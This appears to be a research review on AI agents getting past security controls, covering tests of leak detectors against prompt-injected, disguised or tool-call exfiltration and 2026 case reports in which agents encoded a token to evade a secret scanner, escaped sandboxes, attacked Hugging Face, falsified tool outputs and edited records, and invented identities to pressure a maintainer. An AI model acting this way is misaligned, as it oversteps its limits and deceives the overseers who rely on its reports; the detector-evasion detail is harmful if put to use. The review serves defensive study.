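An impossible task can lead an agent to cheat in other ways too. One of the seven tasks required counting the contents of a dataset that the policy blocked agents from reaching. In 13 trials, agents passed anyway by submitting the exact number the benchmark expected. In one trial Davidovich and colleagues examined, the agent had not obtained the data or counted anything, and they suspect it had memorised the answer during training. The egress filter had worked as intended, but anyone who looked only at the result would have thought the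 agent had done the count.

Agents sometimes stop when they can't finish a task. When the approved service refused them in Dhuri's experiment, they stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs. The tasks were short, and the refusal and the forbidden alternative were both easy to recognise. The agents in the other experiment saw only unexplained errors. It would be useful to know how much of the difference comes from the clarity of the refusal, because a company could easily make refusals clearer.

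Urgent wording, such as "this task is urgent and must be completed", is one of the things that seem to encourage agents to attack a control, according to Irregular. Developers often include such phrases because they improve performance on ordinary work. Irregular doesn't report running the same tasks without the urgent wording, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI's result makes a large effect plausible, but OpenAI tested production prompts in general, not urgent wording specifically. Irregular doesn't think that adding an instruction not to be malicious would reliably stop agents from attacking controls.

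### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that thinks it is being tested may behave differently from one that thinks it is doing real work. Anthropic looks for this in a model's internal activity as well as its words. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

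These transcripts and the sandbox scenarios come from different tests, so the 43% can't be used to correct the 3.1%. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair complaint. If Mythos 5.2 stays inside the sandbox partly because it suspects someone is watching, its rate in ordinary use could be higher than 3.1%.

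But tests could also overstate how badly agents behave, because an agent might do things in a test that it would avoid if it thought real people could be harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

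Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem. It lists as limitations that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes, and that a model's tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. One way to check would be to compare how the same model behaves at the same kind of block in tests and in monitored work, counting jobs in both cases. The published figures don't allow that comparison, because they are per scenario for tests and per completion for monitoring.

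## Tests of leak detectors on disguised secrets

Agents seldom leak secrets on their own, so researchers testing a leak detector usually have to make them do it. In three studies from 2026, researchers planted instructions in text that the model read, telling it to reveal a password or key, and checked whether a detector caught the leak. Two of the studies also covered disguised secrets, which the model had altered so that the original string no longer appeared. All three studies concern hijacked agents, not agents that hide data on their own initiative.

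Some of the detectors read text, as a DLP filter does. Others read the language model's internal activity, the thousands of numbers it calculates for each word it produces. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to find patterns in these numbers. They hope that disguising a secret leaves a trace there even if the finished text looks innocent.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The detector gives every case a score, and a higher score means more suspicion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen leak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, counting ties as half:

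AUC = P(leak scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Suppose a detector scores two leaks at 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless texts at 0.6 and 0.2. The leak scores higher in three of the four pairings of a leak with a harmless text, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector below 0.5 tends to rank leaks as less suspicious than harmless text.

### Output text and internal activity

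*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent five tools, including email and web search, and put secrets in its standing instructions. The agent ran on Qwen-7B, a small open model. In 81 of the 126 scenarios, an attack told the agent to disguise a secret and send it out. The other 45 were harmless. The internal monitor had an AUC of 0.918. The abstract compares this with 0.518 for detection from the output alone, which is barely better than guessing.

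That comparison is unfair to output detection. The 0.518 comes from a method that measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and the researchers report it for a different set of texts. The paper has a better comparison, in which detectors trained on eight kinds of disguise were tested on a ninth.

| Detector | Average AUC | AUC on its hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 0.997 | 0.983 |
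| Qwen-7B reading the finished text | 0.890 | 0.084 |
| DeBERTa, a smaller language model | 0.846 | 0.295 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.818 | 0.552 |

The average gap between the internal monitor and the best text detector was therefore about 0.1, not 0.4. But the text detectors could fail badly on an unfamiliar disguise. At its worst, the Qwen text reader ranked leaks below harmless text more than 90% of the time, presumably because the clues it had learned from other disguises misled it. Pattern matching, the method closest to an ordinary secret scanner, caught none of the leaks in one group of disguises, while the internal monitor caught 90% to 100% of them.

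The 126 scenarios included 81 attacks, of which the model refused 27 and went along with 54. The monitor took one reading before the model wrote anything and another while it was writing. Together, the readings caught 50 of the attacks the model went along with and 19 of those it refused, for a total of 69 out of 81, or 85%. The researchers don't give a false-alarm rate for this setting, but the earlier reading alone would raise false alarms in about 10% of harmless scenarios. When they limited false alarms to 5%, the monitor caught 76% of the attacks.

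False alarms also depended heavily on which model the agent used. Revankar and colleagues tried 46 harmless tasks that involved changing the form of data. The monitor raised no false alarms on Qwen-7B but flagged 19% of the tasks on Mistral-7B and all of them on Phi-3.5. Adjusting the alarm setting with 200 more harmless examples brought Mistral-7B's false alarm rate below 5%. A company would have to run this kind of check on its own model before relying on the monitor.

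The researchers then tried 120 differently worded attacks to see whether any would get a disguised secret past the monitor. None did at the standard setting. However, the model disguised the secret correctly in only six of the 120 trials, so the monitor had only six chances to miss a leak. Catching all six is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%.

### Planted secrets and slow leaks

Two of the same researchers tested a combined system in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026). One part was a probe of the model's internal activity. Another planted fake passwords and keys among the real ones, so that any fake appearing in the output would reveal a leak. The tests used attacks from public collections and a set of disguises that the researchers had kept out of the probe's training. They measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts that resembled the agents' normal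 tasks.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on outgoing text | 55% | 8% |
| Search for planted secrets in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Combined system without internal activity | 71% | 0.8% |
| Internal activity alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full combined system | 94% | 1.8% |

The internal monitor detected far more attacks than the output filter, with fewer false alarms. Part of its lead may come from how the test counts success. The monitor can flag a prompt that seeks a secret even if the model would have refused, but a refusal contains no secret for the output filter to find. In *MIRAGE*, the model refused a third of the attacks.

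The results also varied with the choice of attacks. On another set of prompts, the internal monitor had an AUC of 0.998 and, judging by its F1 score, caught at least 98% of the attacks. The text detectors' AUCs on that set ranged from 0.73 for exact matching to 0.90 for a method that compares meanings, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 8% to 18%. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary and warn that they don't guarantee performance in real use.

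Planted secrets work best against a thief who can't tell which ones are real. If an agent's context contains *m* real secrets and *k* fakes, and the thief takes one at random, the chance of detection is

P = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake. With one real key, four fakes and a 1% miss rate, this comes to 79%. But an evasive agent that needs a key to finish its job doesn't choose at random. It wants the key that works, so the fakes may offer much less protection against it.

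A secret can also leak in small pieces. The researchers wrote 50 conversations, each with 20 turns and four to eight leak attempts. Exact matching detected none of the leaking conversations, a search for planted secrets detected 6%, and Llama Guard, a safety model that judged each turn separately, detected 12%. A third part of the combined system, which added up estimates of how much each turn had revealed, detected 90% with no false blocks.

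The estimate didn't trigger an alarm until turn nine on average. If the leak attempts were evenly spread, two or three would have happened by then. In the five conversations it missed, the leaks came early and the total never reached the alarm level. Because the test used only 50 invented conversations, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

### Leaks that the agent's answer doesn't reveal

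Chauhan and Revankar left out secrets that an agent passes to its tools, such as those in a web request, and they call this a severe blind spot. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of leak by asking an agent to summarise web pages that contained planted instructions to send a secret to an attacker's server. The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 runs with clean pages.

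In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. The data had left through a tool call, so a check on the answer would have missed about 400 leaks, however good it was at recognising secrets. A DLP product that monitors web traffic could at least have inspected those requests.

The setup made leaks easy because the agent used a small Qwen model with few standing instructions, and the secret was in plain view. The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often other agents would obey such a page. The finding about harmless answers should apply more widely, since any agent that can make web requests can send data without telling the user.

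Lan and colleagues also tried several defences, with 30 runs each. The agent leaked in every run without a defence and in 20 of the 30 runs when its instructions warned it not to obey web pages. An allowlist that left out the attacker's address blocked every attempt.

Runs with two simple content filters, one based on keywords and one on randomness, also ended with no leaks, but those results are hard to interpret. With the keyword filter on, the researchers recorded an attempt to leak the secret in only seven of the 30 runs. They suggest that the model sometimes changed the secret's form. If so, those requests should have got past the filter, yet the researchers recorded no leaks. With the randomness filter on, they recorded no attempts, so the filter had nothing to block. According to the paper's abstract, a more elaborate version of the attack bypasses simple DLP, but the researchers tested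 these filters only against the basic version.

### Why a high AUC can still mean missed leaks

AUC averages a detector's performance over every possible alarm setting, but a company has to choose one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested an internal monitor on an agent that had read planted instructions and measured an AUC of 0.92. At a setting meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once. Gao considers the test too small because it fell short of the minimum of 40 such cases set in advance, but a detector that misses all 38 is of little use at that setting.

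Gao's other tests went better. On two datasets about risky requests and refusals, monitors that combined internal activity with visible text had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At the 5% setting they caught 64% and 72% of cases, which is useful, but many readers would expect much higher rates from such high AUCs.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may check an agent many times during one job. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check, just as an evasive agent's chance of getting through grows with each retry. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest agent has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm over ten checks.

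Small tests also can't establish a low false-alarm rate. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a 5% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. *MIRAGE* had 45 harmless scenarios, so a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have about a one in ten chance of raising no false alarms.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* provides much better evidence because it used 1,000 harmless prompts, but its system's 1.8% false-alarm rate could still be a burden. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 prompts a day and ten of them lead to leaks. The system would catch about nine leaks and raise about 180 false alarms, so only about one alert in 20 would be correct.

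### Commercial products and evasive agents

None of the three studies tested a commercial DLP product, so they don't show how often one would miss a disguised secret. There is some reason to expect misses, though. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026) reports that most detection in companies' DLP products still relies on regular expressions or keywords, and a pattern written for a key's original form won't match once the form has changed. A product could reverse common changes before it scans. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that text filters be able to recognise such changes, but advises against relying on these filters alone.

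It is also unclear whether the internal monitors would work on an evasive agent. *MIRAGE* checks for signs that the model is changing the form of data, and those signs might appear whatever the motive. But most of its success came from the reading taken before the model wrote anything, which had an AUC of 0.913 by itself, compared with 0.677 for the reading taken during writing. The prompt already contained the attack instructions at the time of that first reading. An evasive agent starts with an honest request and may decide to hide something only after it is blocked. The monitor could take a new reading at every step, but that would create more chances for false alarms.

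Reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model while it runs. The developer has that access, and so does anyone who runs a model with openly available weights. Many businesses instead use agents through an outside company's service, which normally doesn't give them that access.

For those with access to a model's internals, a probe requires little extra computation because it reuses numbers that the model has already calculated. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts this with having a second language model read the whole output. In Chauhan and Revankar's test, the probe added about one millisecond, compared with 50 for the output filter. But *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to one version of a model, while a text filter is easier to reuse on others. A company that updates its agent would need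 to test the probe again.

Internal monitors can also miss leaks. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained models to leak secrets without alerting these monitors, although they later restored detection. The evasion took deliberate retraining, which an agent can't normally do to itself during a job, so it is more of a worry for a company that downloads an open model from an untrusted source.

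A customer without internal access could still use planted secrets and a running total of estimated leakage. In the single-turn test, a version of the combined system using only these methods detected 71% of attacks with 0.8% false alarms. It caught more attacks than either text filter and raised fewer false alarms, but the attacks again came from outsiders, not from an agent looking for a working key.

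## Case reports from 2026 and what raised the alarm

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had exceeded their permitted limits during internal use or routine tests. These events were not set up to measure evasion, so they can't be used to reliably estimate how often it happens. But they are the best public evidence on whether anyone notices when an agent exceeds its limits, and how soon.

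### The scanner and the long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and was trying out internally on a limited scale. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked this attempt after detecting an authentication token in it. The model then changed the token's form so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

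This is adaptive evasion of a secret scanner. The motive is explicit in both the model's comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI doesn't report whether the credential worked, whether the model ever got the solutions, what drew attention to the case, or how long it took to notice. It presents the case as an example of a model working around an approval system, which suggests that the scanner didn't stop the second attempt. The model's comments showed what it was doing, so a user who read them could have caught something the scanner was likely to miss.

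In another case, the same model got out of its sandbox. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, after spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that let it reach GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. An hour of searching should leave plenty of traces, but OpenAI doesn't mention an alert during that time.

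OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but several other participants had already seen the model's method and later used it in their own entries. Although nothing secret seems to have leaked, the case shows that a fast clean-up can achieve little once something is public.

After these and similar cases, OpenAI paused access to the model, and restored it only after adding a session monitor.

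### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability. Agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's network controls blocked direct access to the internet but allowed the agents to use an internal service that supplied software packages. That service gave them an indirect route to the internet. On July 9, for example, the controls blocked one agent's direct request, and the agent then got through using the service.

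Between July 11 and 13, agents used this access to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The filter on direct connections worked as designed but did very little to prevent the attack.

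OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and instances of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a sweep of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
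| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package service under heavy agent traffic | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving user identities and permissions | OpenAI stopped the tests that day |

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders worked out that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but staff let the test continue, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Hostile-looking traffic is normal in a test of hacking ability, which may have made the alert seem less serious than it was. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

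The response on July 5 was much stronger, but it dealt only with the weaknesses OpenAI knew about. A rebuilt package service came online on July 6, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The tests resumed on July 7. Early on July 8, about 35 hours after those failures, agents reached the internet again.

The alert on July 19 came more than eleven days after that. It concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the attack.

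By then, Hugging Face had already made the breach public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation and had seen an OpenAI address in its evidence, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

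OpenAI also responded slowly on July 19 compared with how fast the agents moved. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner than OpenAI did. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals from this system revealed the intrusion. The attack began on Saturday, July 11, and the company wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection probably took about two days or a little longer. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

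Safety controls in commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

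### The role of unsolved tasks

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed in the messages they left for one another. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

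(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This doesn't prove that giving an agent an impossible task itself causes evasion, and neither does the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues. An agent that can't solve its task also works for longer, which gives it more time to find the messages. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. During training, the model sometimes got a reward after using parts of the system that were supposed to be off limits, which would have encouraged it to do so again. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that this kind of probing increased as training went on.

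### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI invited two outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but received about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

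OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used the shared messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been reading or writing messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks.

METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce correct-looking answers. The agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by cheating.

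They were wrong. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Their belief in the check kept them from submitting, much as a small penalty made contestants cautious in the malware competitions. But they didn't give up. They spent days looking for ways around the imagined check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

The two accounts also differ on whether agents altered records of their actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs visible to its graders or monitors. METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which agents had deliberately falsified a tool's output. For instance, a command that should have returned one word returned a different one.

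The two statements could refer to different records. But METR's investigators thought that a scorer reading transcripts would probably have read ones like those METR received. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope, so nobody has publicly resolved the difference. METR's finding is hard to dismiss because it includes a count and an example. A company shouldn't assume that every output in an agent's transcript is genuine.

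The falsified outputs the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, and the transcripts showed the steps agents took to set them up. Some agents tried to edit their records afterward, but the investigators saw no case in which this worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

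These findings have limits. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors, some of which they didn't catch for a while, and it missed at least one case of falsified output, so the true share is probably above 7%. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators say that, apart from a few places they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The independent review didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of its alerts.

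### AISI's test with open internet access

Unlike the agents in the other cases, AISI's were allowed to use the internet, so that they could download tools. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off by AISI. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how agents could and couldn't use the internet.

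In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI considered unsanctioned. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). This comparison is less reliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub for others to use, and later agents found them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code anyway. No automatic tool is credited with stopping the attempt, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

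AISI noticed the activity on the morning of July 28, up to three days after it began on July 25. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents as they worked, but its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. The agent triggered this alert by trying to get around a restriction on GitHub. Unsanctioned actions that looked like normal web traffic might not have been flagged.

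Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. Within an hour, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 transcripts, using automatic scans and expert readers, and found the unsanctioned actions in other runs.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

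The models didn't bypass a control to do this. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The tests ran on systems belonging to Irregular, the security company whose experiments on blocked agents were described earlier. In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real company. OpenAI reported a very similar mistake with its own models in Irregular's tests. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how well controls resist evasion, but quite a lot about how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed.

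Anthropic began reading the transcripts on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

An outside system did react quickly in one incident. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the company lost credentials as a result.

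In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August, about seven months after it happened. The first review had missed the incident because it left out transcripts from a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. After finding it, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for a closer look by Claude, and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

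The search found all four known cases again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four, so the true detection rate could be quite low. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, which further weakens the evidence.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. After further tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. It conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It found no attempt to conceal anything, so the models still weren't evasive.

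Ross McKerchar of Sophos argues that both companies' incidents were failures of containment and that the basics of security still decide the outcome (McKerchar, 2026). That fits Anthropic's case well, because a properly closed connection would have prevented it. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had blocked direct connections and its agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service they needed for their work.

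### Comparing the alarms

| Case | Control the agent met | Did it hold? | What raised the alarm | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Secret scanner | It blocked the first attempt; OpenAI doesn't report the result of the second | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Refusal of direct internet access | Yes for direct connections, but an indirect path was open | At OpenAI, an alert about other activity; at Hugging Face, AI-assisted detection | 11 days at OpenAI, counting from July 8; about two days at Hugging Face |
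| AISI | No general block on internet access; human review of the code | The reviewer refused the code | General traffic monitoring | Up to three days |
| Anthropic | None, because of a misconfiguration | Not tested | A review of transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents; seven months for the fourth |

None of the three organisations credits a secret scanner, a DLP product or a static analysis tool with raising the alarm. Unusual traffic or requests triggered the alerts at OpenAI and AISI, regardless of what data the agents were handling. This agrees with the malware research, where behaviour was harder to disguise than content. But we don't know how many false alarms these systems raise, and AISI's staff might not have responded so quickly to a monitor that raised hundreds a week.

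Having an alarm wasn't enough, either. AISI stopped everything within an hour of its first alert, but OpenAI received an alert on June 27, investigated it correctly up to a point, and let the test go on. A better detector would not have changed that decision. A rule requiring a run to stop after such an alert until someone showed the alert was harmless might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have interrupted many legitimate tests.

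Anthropic had complete transcripts for months, but nobody had examined them closely enough. Each run in its four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor running in real time would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents from its first report. The filter against hacking in its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the monitor that reviews an agent's actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

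### How well the cases represent ordinary work

Three of the four cases come from tests in which the developers' usual safeguards were off and agents had instructions to attack something. An agent told to break into a computer will probe its surroundings more than one told to tidy a spreadsheet. Together with OpenAI's finding about production prompts, this suggests that a company using the same models for office work should expect far fewer such incidents.

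It should still expect some, though. The long-running model was in internal use when it evaded the scanner, and it had no instructions to attack anything. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also found some mundane examples from training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, which its tools didn't allow. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. These tasks are closer to what a business might ask of an agent, and in both cases the agent had no ordinary way to complete them.

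The rates are even harder to apply elsewhere. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. Most of the gap probably reflects what each organisation counted. Every agent in AISI's test had open internet access and worked on a very similar, difficult challenge. Anthropic counted only serious break-ins as incidents, and its total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did.

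The detection times are probably too optimistic. A breach that takes two years to discover can't appear in a report written after two months, so cases that people notice quickly are overrepresented. Cases that nobody ever notices don't appear at all. Anthropic's incidents nearly went unnoticed, since Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement.

The organisations that reported these cases are also unusual in that they kept detailed transcripts, had specialists to read them, and chose to publish what they found. A company that doesn't keep its agents' transcripts couldn't repeat Anthropic's search, so having no known incidents would be very weak evidence that its controls had worked.

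## How many agent leaks are mistakes

The incidents in the previous section became public because they were unusual. Many leaks involving agents are more ordinary, such as a password left in a file that somebody then publishes. If most leaks are like that, tools built to catch careless people are still worth having, even if they do badly against an evasive agent. Several organisations have counted leaks or incidents, but they counted different things, and few recorded whether the agent knew it was getting around a control.

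### Secrets in AI-assisted code

The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning. It reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, up 34% from the year before. GitGuardian scans the commits automatically and classes one as AI-assisted if the attached records name an AI tool as author or co-author.

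Commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up 0.4% of the commits GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. GitGuardian puts their leak rate at 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all commits. But its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, or 3.1%, and a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month. GitGuardian must have counted the two figures differently, but it doesn't explain how. By December the monthly rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working without AI.

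Commit size may explain part of the earlier gap. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as other commits, so each had more places where a key could be left by mistake.

These figures don't show whether a person or the agent made the mistake. A person may have pasted the key, or the agent may have copied it from another file. In a co-authored commit, a person still decided to save the result. Evasion would hardly appear in the count of 28.65 million, because GitGuardian finds leaks with a scanner and would miss any key that an agent disguised well enough.

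*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), an academic comparison of five coding agents, found hardcoded credentials in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project), compared with 2.2% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 3.3%, while Codex and Cursor were both at 0.5%. GitGuardian's doubled leak rate may therefore reflect one product in 2025 more than AI-written code in general.

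### Mistakes in new places

Some leaks come from how an agent stores its settings. Claude Code asks permission before running most commands, and a user can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password in the command.

Apiiro, a security company, searched public GitHub projects for these files. It found 104,185, of which 1,122 contained at least one secret (toolpotion, 2026, *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo*). It found another 1,160 secrets in places such as old versions of projects and saved conversations with agents (InfoQ, 2026, *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature*). In total, it found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 projects (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*).

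Apiiro also ran Gitleaks on the 1,122 files, and it flagged 564 of them, or half. The same scanner found 88% of the distinct secrets in SecretBench. Nobody was trying to evade the scanner in either case, so a scanner can do much worse on agents' mistakes than on older human ones. Catching half is still useful, and a new rule could probably catch many of the rest.

People also make new mistakes when they set agents up. Developers often write an instruction file for an agent, and some paste a working key into it. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential this way, the credential did not appear in any of the project's other documentation, according to Radware's *The New .env*.

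Agents can also publish material that a secret scanner isn't designed to read. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations to public GitHub projects, including some that showed billing records. A DLP product that extracts text from images might have caught some of the screenshots if it was monitoring uploads to GitHub.

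### Incidents with no attacker

Incident catalogues cover more kinds of harm than leaked keys. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports for Cyera, a data-security company. They sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand, and verified 344 relevant cases. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

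Only 22 cases fall under data and secrets exposure. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, so it's unclear what share the 22 represent. Some cases also have little to do with an agent's choices. In one, a retailer's AI customer-service system exposed customer records through a publicly accessible database.

Halamish and Tokarev didn't record intent, and one of their categories, with 59 cases, mixes agents that had no access limits with agents that bypassed guardrails. Even a detailed report can be ambiguous. A coding agent working for PocketOS, a software company, was supposed to stay in a test environment. After a problem with its credentials, it deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. This might be evasion if the agent understood the problem as a refusal, but it was a mistake if the agent thought it was repairing a fault.

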